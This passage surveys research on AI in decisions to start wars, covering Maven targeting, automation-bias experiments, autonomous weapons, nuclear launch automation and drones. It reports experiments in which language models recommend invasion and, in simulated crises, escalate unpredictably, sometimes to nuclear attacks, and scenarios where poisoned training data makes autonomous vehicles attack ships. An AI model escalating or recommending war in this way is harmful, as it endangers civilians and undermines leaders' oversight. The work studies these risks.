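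Integrators therefore influence war more often than they control it. They could hide a warning by accident or on purpose, but this could prevent a war only if the leader had no other source. The greater problem is that few people outside the project know what the integrators have chosen. A parliamentary committee can question the head of an intelligence agency about an assessment, but it is unlikely to ask about an alarm setting it has never heard of.

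Leaders can make the integrators' job harder by preferring simple tools to flexible ones. When the US military tested planning software in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the more flexible tool they had. A busy head of government will probably want a single number. Integrators also have few chances to test a system with the people who will use it, because a country has only a handful of top decision makers and elections replace them.

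Governments sometimes skip integration altogether. In 2025 senior American officials discussed a planned attack on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. They accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had stored the journalist's number under another contact's name. Signal's encryption worked, but nobody had checked whether an ordinary phone was safe for the discussion.

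AI advice may also need more people than its buyers expect. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that computers have created new work for people as well as replacing some of it. Commercial AI does well where it has plenty of data and many chances to learn, and war offers neither. The article cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel on Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme in the 1980s and argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the war in which it had to work. Software that advises on starting a war has the same problem, since each case usually involves a new enemy and there are few past examples.

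### Choosing targets and choosing war

The best-documented American system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon programme that Google left in 2018. It combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Twenty people could match the performance of an Iraq War targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000.

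In the 2026 war on Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes, which once took hours or days. Kahn and colleagues call such software a key part of how US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period. They base this on a published account by Manson, not an official evaluation.

Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. Early reports claimed that officers had only seconds to check Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the commanders who set that level had more control than the software or the officers who approved each target.

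All these systems help to fight a war that leaders have already chosen. The accounts of Maven do not show that any software advised Trump to attack Iran. But software that speeds up targeting could make a later war look more attractive without recommending it, because a president who believes his forces can destroy thousands of targets in a few days has more reason to expect a short war.

Software that predicts attacks bears more directly on the decision to fight. Between 2019 and 2021, US special-forces intelligence officers and contractors built a system called Raven Sentry to forecast insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. It used weather data, news reports, social media and commercial satellite images, and was reportedly about 70 per cent accurate. Rhombus Power, an American company, claims its models predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, though US officials were also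 warning about the Russian build-up by late 2021. Outsiders cannot tell how useful such a system is without a list of its false alarms. Even a correct prediction does not settle whether a government should strike first, negotiate or strengthen its defences.

### How readily people defer to software

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the software gave no alert. In 2003, a wrong classification by the US Patriot missile system and an organisational habit of relying on its automated settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

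People can also reject good advice from software, a tendency that researchers call algorithm aversion. According to Kahn and colleagues, the computer system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew decided otherwise under extreme stress and shot it down. A rule that only required people to trust software less would make this kind of mistake more likely.

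Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people rely too much or too little on AI advice. They studied 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Each person tried to identify aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the pattern to beginners learning enough to feel confident before they learn where the technology fails.

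A minister who uses a chatbot every day but has never studied its weaknesses might belong with the overconfident beginners. The experiment cannot confirm this, because Horowitz and Kahn chose a task that fairly junior military staff would do, partly so that members of the public could reasonably stand in for them.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed it. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets study military technology and decision-making, which may have helped, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove it. The comparison group had taken the test by mid-2023, so the cadets' two more years of experience with chatbots could also explain part of the difference.

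Paul Lushenko's research on the US military is broadly consistent with these results. As Kahn and colleagues summarise it, people in his samples trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about its proper use and oversight. However, stated trust is weaker evidence than how people use advice, and neither line of research includes observations of a head of government in a crisis.

Training may help less when the software is usually right. Lyell and Coiera concluded in a 2016 review that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. A system that has been right about routine troop movements for years could therefore be hardest to question in an unfamiliar crisis, when its record is least relevant. A decision to go to war also has no known correct answer to check against, unlike the identity of the aircraft in these experiments.

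### What language models recommend

Deferring to a model matters more if the model tends to recommend war. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested what makes language models favour military intervention. Its five scenarios included a pre-emptive war, a humanitarian intervention and an attack on a self-governing island. Each prompt cast the model as the leader of a nuclear-armed country and asked for a score from 0 to 100, where 100 meant it would definitely invade within a month.

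Each scenario had seven factors that could be high or low, which gives 2⁷ = 128 versions per scenario and 640 altogether. Chupilkin ran each version 100 times on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. The average score was 34.9, and about a fifth of the 64,000 answers scored above 50.

| Change in the scenario | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support rises from 25 to 65 per cent | +25.6 |
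| Chance of a quick victory rises from at most 30 to at least 70 per cent | +22.9 |
| International condemnation goes from limited to universal | −8.9 |
| The invader's military deaths rise from at most 1,000 to at least 10,000 | −7.6 |
| Economic loss rises from at most 2 to at least 5 per cent of GDP | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths rise from at most 5,000 to at least 10,000 | −5.7 |
| The opportunity to attack is about to close | +1.1 |

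Chupilkin is concerned that the likely harms of war affected the model's answers less than public support and the chance of victory did. But the size of each effect depends partly on the range he chose for that factor. Military deaths rose about tenfold between the low and high versions, while civilian deaths only doubled, so the table doesn't fairly rank the factors by their influence on the model. In one scenario, a partner country had asked for help against an invasion, but the question put to the model was whether to invade that partner. This mistake makes the scenario's average score of 43.4, the highest of any scenario, hard to interpret.

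In a real government, officials would supply the estimates of public support and victory, so they could influence the model's advice. Two favourable estimates together raised the score by about 48 points. An optimistic general could therefore obtain a warlike recommendation without altering the model. The British dossier of September 2002, for example, could have misled a model as well as members of Parliament.

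The choice of model matters too. Chupilkin ran one scenario, a war over spheres of influence, on four more models.

| Model | Average score | Share of answers above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 0.1 per cent |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.6 | 4.4 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 3.0 | 26.5 | 5.8 per cent |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | 18.9 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.1 | 36.7 per cent |

Chupilkin calls the results "remarkably consistent", mainly because higher domestic support raised every model's score for willingness to invade. The differences between models seem at least as important. A better chance of victory lowered Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by about 8 points. Switching from GPT-4o to Sonnet raised the average score by 37 points, more than any single fact in the scenario did for any model. All five models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but a government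 that changes models could still change the advice it gets without anyone intending to.

#### Simulated crises

Other researchers have let language models play against each other. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight fictional countries, with options ranging from negotiation to a nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs included nuclear attacks. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. No model gave in to its opponent, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

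These games give each model powers that few real leaders have. A simulated president has no cabinet that can resign and no generals who can object. Nobody in the game dies, and a model may produce the kind of dramatic story that its training data contains. The simulations can show how a model tends to respond, which a government should know before buying it, but not how often officials would follow its advice.

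Comparisons with people are more informative, because human leaders escalate too. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had national-security experts and language models play through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. In a 2020 wargame that Assaad and Williams describe, AI systems interpreted human signals of deterrence poorly, which made escalation more likely. For example, a state might move ships as a warning, and the other side's software could classify the move as preparation for an attack.

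### Judgement about success

A long-standing principle of just war theory holds that a state should not fight without a reasonable prospect of success. AI can process far more data than a cabinet can, but Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, thinks it would more often distort the judgement of that prospect than improve it, partly because success has no fixed meaning. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. Someone has to choose one of these before a model can estimate the chance of achieving it.

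Two American wars illustrate Renic's concern. In Vietnam, US officials relied on counts of enemy dead and underestimated their opponents' will to keep fighting. In Libya in 2011, software would probably have predicted NATO's military victory, but that forecast would have helped little in judging whether the country would hold together afterwards.

Both mistakes happened without AI, and Renic admits that people have a dismal record of predicting wars. Many Russian and Western experts expected Ukraine to fall quickly in 2022. A leader could also ask a model about the years after a victory, though the answer would be less reliable. Renic's most convincing point is that a number can narrow a discussion. Ministers who are told the chance of victory is 82 per cent may argue about whether the figure should be 75, and spend less time on what they want the victory to achieve.

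It is also hard to tell afterwards whether advice on war was good. Müller and colleagues contrast such advice with secret codes, where a failure can become clear if an enemy breaks the code and acts on a message. If a state attacks first because software predicted an invasion from troop movements, nobody can establish whether the invasion would have happened. The same is true of human advice. But governments could check smaller forecasts, such as whether troops will reach a border by a certain date, and keep a record of which advisers and models were right.

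### Learning from a war and answering for it

Governments sometimes learn from bad wars because people remember what went wrong. An analyst who misjudged Iraq can explain her reasoning, and her colleagues can change how they work. Some political theorists fear that AI would weaken this learning. If software produced the bad assessment, the supplier might replace the software with a new version, and officials would learn little about the mistake. Analysts who rarely write assessments may also lose the skill to spot a poor one.

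The Iraq Inquiry could compare the government's public claims with the underlying intelligence because the documents had survived. An inquiry into a war that AI helped to justify would need the officials' prompts, the data the system used, the model version and all of its answers. The prompts alone would not be enough. Chupilkin ran each scenario 100 times because the same prompt could produce different scores, and as far as he knew, only OpenAI's models had a setting that allowed others to reproduce his results. An official could repeat a prompt until the model gave a useful answer, then delete the other answers.

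AI-assisted decisions could be easier to examine than ordinary ones if the records are complete. Nobody records every conversation between a president and an adviser, but a computer can automatically store every exchange with an AI. The obstacle is political, since leaders who prefer to deliberate in secret have little reason to preserve answers that contradicted them.

A leader remains legally responsible for an order whatever advice came before it. Erskine and Miller worry that people will treat AI systems as if they could bear responsibility, which would let leaders avoid some of the blame. Leaders made a similar excuse after 2003, when they blamed faulty intelligence for the claims about Iraqi weapons. Blaming software may be more persuasive, because the public cannot question the software and its supplier may refuse to explain how it works.

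### Where AI could strengthen a leader's judgement

The same software can move control towards a leader or away from her, depending on who uses it. In the earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's model, the leader mastered the facts in 20 per cent of cases and approved her staff's proposal in 72 per cent. If AI helped her to master the facts in half of all cases, she would approve their proposal in only 45 per cent (0.5 × 0.9). If only her staff had the software, and they mastered the facts in 99 per cent of cases instead of 90, she would approve their proposal in about 79 per cent (0.8 × 0.99). The fall to 45 per cent assumes that the leader really understands more. If she only feels better informed, she is relying on the software without checking it, as she relied on her staff before.

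Officials could also use AI to raise questions that a small group has neglected. With today's models, a junior British official in 2002 could have asked for the case that Iraq no longer had chemical and biological weapons, and read it within minutes. But objections help only if leaders are willing to consider them, and Robin Cook's colleagues went ahead with the invasion despite his doubts.

Practice is another possible benefit. Sjøgren interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers for a 2022 study and found that they relied on professional judgement, discretion and intuition for key planning decisions. Intuition usually improves with repetition and feedback, but few officers advise on the start of more than one or two wars. Simulated crises could give them experience without their mistakes doing harm, as long as the simulated opponents behave somewhat like real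 ones.

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argued in 2024 that AI could complement human decision makers in a nuclear crisis but should not replace them. For example, it might help a leader see how her defensive preparations look to the other side. This use is attractive because the leader is asking for interpretations, so she and her colleagues still decide what to do.

### Rival models in one government

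A foreign ministry, a defence ministry and an intelligence agency could each have their own model. This might spread influence, since no single group of engineers would control what reaches the leader. It could also give the leader more freedom to choose the advice she wants.

Suppose a leader consults several AI models about a particular war, and each has a 20 per cent chance of supporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one supports it is 49 per cent with three models (1 − 0.8³) and 67 per cent with five. If she needed the support of all the models, the chance with three would be less than 1 per cent. So extra models restrain a leader only if some rule or custom makes her answer the ones that advise against war.

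The models may not be independent either. A few companies build most of the leading ones, so separate agencies could be using versions of the same product and missing the same things. In that case, three matching assessments would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Even without AI, US leaders had rival assessments of Iraq in 2002. An office under Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senior officials that Iraq had stronger links to al-Qaeda than the intelligence agencies had jointly concluded. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and recorded its dissent in the classified estimate that Congress received before voting to authorise the war. Few members reportedly read the full document.

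## Could an automated system start a war?

A leader who receives advice from a model still has to give the order. In automated self-defence, people give the order beforehand by writing a rule, which the system applies later, possibly without their knowledge at the time.

Navies already automate defence on a small scale with guns such as the American Phalanx, which shoots at missiles about to hit a ship. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) expect machine learning to extend this to systems that can counter-attack, perhaps using weapons from across a country's armed forces.

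### Who decides, and when

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, suggests that automated self-defence may be a kind of delegation, like Eisenhower's advance permission for seven officials to launch nuclear weapons. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she gives the example of a state that hides harmful software in an adversary's networks. The state's cyber defences could later trigger that software in response to an attack, causing physical damage without a new order.

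An officer with delegated authority to attack can still choose not to. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. According to Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, the submarine had nuclear torpedoes and permission to use them without asking Moscow. Its crew had been out of contact for two days and believed the Americans were trying to sink them. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent was required for a launch, disagreed and refused. Software that follows a launch rule allows no such refusal unless its designers include a person who can refuse.

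| When | What people or software settle | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Years before | Whether a system may use force by itself | Leaders, defence ministry, sometimes the legislature |
| Months before | What counts as an attack, and how to respond | Officers, lawyers, engineers |
| Days before | Where to send the system and whether to switch it on | A commander |
| At that moment | Whether the rule fits what the sensors record | Software |
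| Hours after | Whether to apologise, stop or keep fighting | Leaders on both sides |

The people who approved the rule and switched the system on decided to use force, but without knowing when or against whom. After that, the system can start an exchange of fire without anyone's agreement. An adversary that knows the rule also gains some control, because it can choose when to set the system off.

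### Flawed, poisoned and competing systems

Deeks's policy brief in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a submission to the United Nations, lists three sources of error: poor training, data poisoned by another state, and unplanned encounters between two AI systems. Deeks has illustrated each with uncrewed underwater vehicles that patrol and fire missiles at anything they identify as an attacker.

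In the case of the flawed system, the vehicles have passed the military's normal tests. Two foreign warships then sail peacefully through the state's coastal waters, as international law allows. The vehicles misread this as preparation for an attack and sink both ships, and the developers may never find out why.

In the poisoning case, an enemy tampers with the data used to train the vehicles. The vehicles then misidentify a neighbouring country's cruise ship, carrying 1,000 passengers, as a warship about to attack, and fire at it and at a naval centre on the neighbour's territory. Neither government wanted to fight, and the enemy has not fired a shot, but the two countries may now go to war.

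The competing systems both work as their designers intended:

1. State A's vehicles meet State B's just outside A's waters and use sonar to examine them.
2. B's vehicles jam the sonar, as their training requires.
3. A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots nearby.
4. B's vehicles treat any shot in their direction as an attack, and sink A's vehicles with missiles.

Each of these rules sounds fairly moderate, and a human crew would probably have recognised a warning shot. But neither government had tested its vehicles against another uncrewed system.

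An exchange like this is not yet a war. No one has died, and leaders on both sides can still treat it as an accident. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the likely deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Leaders would find it much harder to hold back if two crewed warships were sunk. Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive a machine's error less readily than a human's, and advises states to hesitate before deploying systems that are no more accurate than people.

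Leys is more hopeful and argues that, with the right rules, autonomous weapons could prevent unintended escalation. A frightened crew may shoot first to save their own lives, but a state can order an uncrewed vehicle to hold fire until it is hit. That advantage disappears if the vehicle is too valuable to lose or must protect people nearby.

### Answering a cyberattack

Governments have the strongest practical reason to automate decisions in cyber defense, where an attack can finish before anyone reads the alert. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (Deeks 2020) describes Tutelage, an American system that inspects three million packets of data a second on an unclassified Pentagon network. An automated response could harm people abroad if it disabled the computer that sent a packet instead of just blocking the packet.

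To counter-attack lawfully, software would have to work out how serious the incoming attack was, choose a type of response that the law allows, and keep that response necessary and proportionate. Deeks and colleagues think software can detect a live cyberattack fairly easily, because attacks leave measurable patterns, but they expect proportionality to be much harder to assess. Governments also weigh an attacker's identity and intent before calling something an armed attack. In 2020, Deeks considered it virtually impossible for an automated system to judge intent.

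Cyberattackers usually route their attacks through other people's computers, so an automatic response could hit a bystander. An attacker could cause this deliberately, for example by attacking through a third country's power network so that the victim's response damages the network and draws that country into the fight. Two states that both use automatic counter-attacks could also enter an armed conflict before either government notices.

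Cyberattacks have rarely escalated in this way. A state that wants to retaliate often hasn't found a weakness it can exploit in its attacker's systems, and leaders have been reluctant to hit back. Deeks makes a plausible but untested argument that autonomy could weaken both restraints, because software can find weaknesses faster and respond before a leader has time to hesitate.

### Which acts count as force, and what care a state owes

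The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Firing missiles at a warship plainly counts as force. A cyber operation can count too if its effects are severe enough. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, gave three commonly cited examples in 2012: causing a nuclear plant to melt down, opening a dam above a town, and disabling air traffic control so that aircraft crash. Very few known cyber operations have had effects nearly that severe.

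Smaller acts are harder to classify. Under the US Navy's legal handbook, warning shots are not a use of force. On that view, B's missiles were the first use of force in the sonar encounter, even though A's vehicles fired first. Poisoning another state's training data would usually be unlawful interference rather than force, but the case for calling it force is stronger if the poisoner could foresee that missiles would follow.

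The Charter has no specific rule for a state that defends itself against an attack that never existed. On a strict reading, the state has broken the law however careful it was, while a looser reading excuses an honest and reasonable mistake. The United States suggested something like the looser view after the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, and several other governments seemed to agree. Some lawyers, however, conclude from states' practice that a state is responsible even for force it did not intend.

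Deeks tentatively favours the looser test, but sets demanding conditions for AI. A reasonable state would train the system on enough good data, test it realistically, hire friendly hackers to attack it, try it against a rival system, and require very high accuracy before deploying it. The state that sank the two warships would probably fail this test. Both states in the sonar encounter would also fail, since uncrewed vehicles are now common enough for navies to expect such encounters.

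This test applies to what officials did in the months before the shot, when they made the real decision. But it will not calm a crisis by itself. A government that has just lost two ships must decide within hours whether the attack was an accident, and it may have only the other side's word. To convince that government, the state at fault might have to hand over the vehicles' records, which few navies would do willingly.

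### Perimeter and the false alarm of 1983

Nuclear forces need separate treatment because a mistaken launch could destroy cities before leaders could correct it. The Soviet Union came closest to automating a nuclear launch. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear attack. If it could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to the lower-level official operating it (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*).

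According to former Soviet officers, the leadership had to activate Perimeter in a crisis, and sensors then monitored for the shock, light and radiation of nuclear explosions. Officers in a protected bunker would then have launched rockets that broadcast orders to the remaining missiles. The system entered service in the mid-1980s, and a Russian commander said in 2011 that it still existed. Moscow has never published the design, so outsiders cannot confirm how much of it was automatic. If the officers' accounts are right, software determined who could order a launch, but people still had to carry it out.

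Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, opens *Army of None* with the night of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Petrov reported a false alarm because he thought the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and ground radar had detected nothing. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

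Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have rejected the warning even if he had passed it on. So it is uncertain how close the world came to war. But the incident shows that the person who checks a warning can matter as much as the one who gives the order.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states.

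| State | Earlier statement | Latest statement listed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022: a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions | May 2026: the Trump administration repeated this, "in all cases" |
| Britain | 2022: human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times | 2024: endorsed the Seoul summit document, which calls for human control |
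| France | 2022: joint promise with the United States and Britain | 2026: referred to that promise in a report on its nuclear policy |
| China | 2024: the statement with Biden | November 2025: people must take ultimate responsibility, and relevant weapons must stay under human control |
| Russia | 2024: human control is an important constraint on weapons that use AI | 2026: human judgement plays a decisive role in nuclear matters |
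| India | None | February 2026: nuclear decisions will remain under human control |
| Pakistan | 2024: endorsed the Seoul summit document | Told the UN that it supports human control and wants every nuclear state to promise it |

The list has no statement from Israel or North Korea. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system, though this may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a machine.

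New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that the Biden–Xi statement was easy to agree to, because national leaders were unlikely to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons anyway. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that leaders would keep that decision. They cite Perimeter as a precedent and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a state would have the strongest reason to break the promise of human control, and other governments would find it very hard to check whether it had.

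The promises also differ in what counts as human control. A human "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" can only step in to stop it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that each country has its own understanding of human control and that some may count either arrangement. Russia has opposed including terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them.

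The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Perimeter might well have complied with it, since officers would have made the final launch. Petrov's work helped inform the decision. The American, British and French promises cover that kind of work, but the Biden–Xi statement does not mention it. If software had replaced him and sent a false warning to the Soviet leader, who then ordered a launch, this would still have complied with the statement because a human made the decision.

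### What a human approval is worth

How much protection human approval provides depends on how likely the person is to refuse when the warning is false. Suppose a country's warning system produces five convincing false alarms over several decades, and the person in charge judges each one separately.

| Chance of rejecting each false alarm | Chance of at least one mistaken launch |
|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 5 per cent |
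| 90 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 97 per cent |
| No human check | Certain |

Every row except the last would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls this principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

A US president could not personally examine the satellite data in the few minutes available. It is easier to refuse to act on a warning with separate evidence, as Petrov had from the radar. If software merged satellite and radar data into a single estimate that an attack was 95 per cent likely, the officer on duty might never see that the two sources disagreed. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, would make the officer even less likely to refuse.

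Better software could have the opposite effect by comparing the two sources in seconds and showing the officer that only one had detected missiles. The design of the warning screen may therefore matter more than a general promise of human control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends using AI to strengthen human oversight, and suggests that governments limit their own use of AI because international limits would be hard to verify.

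### The case for automatic retaliation

The strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand to deter a nuclear attack. Suppose an enemy thinks a surprise strike has a 60 per cent chance of killing the leadership before it can order retaliation, and so sees a 40 per cent chance of retaliation. If an automatic system would respond 95 per cent of the time when the leaders are dead, that chance rises to 97 per cent (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95).

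Automatic retaliation could also reduce the pressure to fire early. A leader who fears dying in the first strike has to act on a warning that may be false. If she knows that retaliation will follow even if she dies, she can wait for an actual explosion. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, defended it on these grounds. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it did little to deter the Americans, but it could still have made Soviet leaders more patient.

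This is a good argument for making retaliation certain, but a weaker one for automating it. A state can get much the same security from submarines that an enemy cannot find and commanders who survive an attack. In Erskine's collection, Benjamin Zala suggests using AI to calculate evasive manoeuvres during an attack, and argues that better detection of unusual activity could make a state more confident that its weapons would survive. A software mistake might then cause an unnecessary manoeuvre rather than a nuclear launch.

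A state could also use automation for aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz asked more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. Some were told that people would control the launch, and others that a computer would order it automatically. The automated threat made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe Russia would carry it out. Among the MPs, support for backing down was nine points higher when the threat was automated.

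On average, the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable, so it is harder to explain why they were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain what a computer would do. The result could also be due to chance, since nine percentage points is a difference of only four or five people if about 50 MPs read each version. A real government would have to convince its enemies that it had given up control, and it would have an obvious reason to bluff.

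### Who is left in control

Automation gives more control to the people who write the rules, most of whom work for the executive. Deeks expects legislatures to lose influence because they may not know a system exists or understand it, and they have no time to object before it acts. Congress spent months trying to see the classified policy on approving offensive cyber operations. A 2018 law requires the defence secretary to report certain cyber operations within 48 hours, but an automated exchange could be over in seconds. Deeks also expects defence ministries to take influence from foreign ministries, whose diplomats would normally argue for other options during a crisis.

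This concentration isn't inevitable, because officials write the rules for automated systems in peacetime, when a legislature has months to question them rather than the single day it may have in an ordinary crisis. A parliamentary committee could ask what an automated vehicle will do when another vessel jams its sonar, and refuse to pay for it until the navy gives a good answer. Automation could then give legislators an earlier say over the use of force than they usually get, if the executive is willing to show them the rules.

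The officials who write the rules control only the situations they foresee. In the sonar encounter, A's officials chose to fire warning shots and B's chose to answer gunfire with missiles, but nobody chose the battle. If an enemy has poisoned the data or staged an attack, that enemy may have more control over the outcome than the government that owns the weapons. Automated self-defence can concentrate control in a few officials in normal conditions, yet leave nobody in control during the kind of accident most likely to start a war.

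If automated systems started fighting between conventional forces, leaders would usually regain control within hours, because they could still refuse to continue. They would need a working way to switch the systems off and enough trust in the other side to do so first. Leaders could not call missiles back after an automatic nuclear launch.

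## Do forces with fewer soldiers make war easier to choose?

Machines can also affect the decision to go to war without starting one themselves. If they take over work that used to put soldiers at risk, a government can fight with fewer deaths among its own people, and voters and legislators may be more willing to let it. Critics of military drones have made this argument for years. It has four steps:

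1. Deaths among a country's own forces reduce public support for a war.
2. Machines reduce those deaths.
3. Leaders are readier to fight when they expect public support.
4. Machines therefore make war easier to choose.

Peter Singer, an American writer on military robots, worried that politicians could avoid "the political consequences of the condolence letter" (quoted by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh). The pilot of a drone such as the American Reaper already sits far from the fighting. AI could extend that protection to soldiers whose jobs still require them to be nearby.

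### Which wars would become acceptable

Suppose a country expects to gain 50 from a war and to lose 60 in lives and money. It would end up 10 worse off, so a public that weighed both would reject the war. If machines cut the country's losses to 40, it would end up 10 better off, and the same public would accept the war. The other side might lose 100 in either case, but neither calculation includes that loss. Including it would turn the second war's gain of 10 into a combined loss of 90.

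| Expected gain | Result when the war costs 60 | Result when it costs 40 | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −30 | −10 | No, the public rejects the war both times |
| 50 | −10 | +10 | Yes |
| 70 | +10 | +30 | No, the public accepts the war both times |

Machines change the decision only when the expected gain is between 40 and 60. A country fighting for survival would go to war with or without them, and a war with little to gain would not be worth fighting either way. With machines, even a leader without political bias, in Jackson and Morelli's sense, would choose the war in the middle row.

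A state that expects to lose less in a war might still not start one, because a threat could get it what it wants. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) explains this with the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and each would suffer losses worth 20 in the fighting. Each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from war, so both would prefer any split that gives each at least 30. If machines cut one state's losses to 5, it expects 45 from war and will reject any smaller share. The shares for that state that both sides would accept narrow from 30–70 to 45–70. Peace is still possible, but on worse terms for the other state and with less room for misjudgement.

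### How voters react to deaths

American support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as casualties rose. The deaths may not have caused the fall, because a war that drags on also looks less winnable. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler, whose work Walsh and Schulzke review, found that whether the public expected success mattered most, and that Americans would tolerate deaths in a war they thought important and likely to succeed.

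Soldiers' deaths restrain some governments much less than others. Russia has suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties in Ukraine, and Putin has kept fighting. A ruler who does not depend on voters gains little political freedom by replacing soldiers with robots, although he may want robots because he is short of soldiers.

Walsh and Schulzke directly tested the effect of drones on support for an attack. They told Americans that al-Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and planned to attack American targets. Each participant read one of three plans for destroying the bases: missiles from drones, bombs from crewed aircraft, or an assault by paratroopers. A representative sample of 1,000 adults and an online sample of 1,202 rated the plan they had read on a seven-point scale, from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack".

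All three plans had substantial support. In the representative sample, the odds of someone giving the highest rating were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones. For example, if 40 per cent of people gave drones the top rating, about 32 per cent would give it to paratroopers. Participants expected more American deaths from a ground assault, but they did not think drones were more likely to succeed or to spare civilians. Expected American deaths therefore probably explain most of the difference in support.

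Walsh and Schulzke found no significant difference between drones and crewed aircraft. American pilots have seldom died fighting enemies with weak air defences, so using drones removes a risk that was already small. Drones would offer a larger political advantage against an enemy able to shoot down many aircraft, but those in service when the book was published were slower than crewed jets and easier to hit. Machines that could replace infantry would make a bigger difference, because the alternative would be sending paratroopers.

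The experiment's design may partly explain even the modest gap in support between drones and paratroopers. Leaders may choose drones when a mission looks especially dangerous for troops, so people can infer something about the conflict from the choice of weapon. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the design in three experiments but led participants to believe that the weather had determined the choice. Support for drones and ground troops did not differ.

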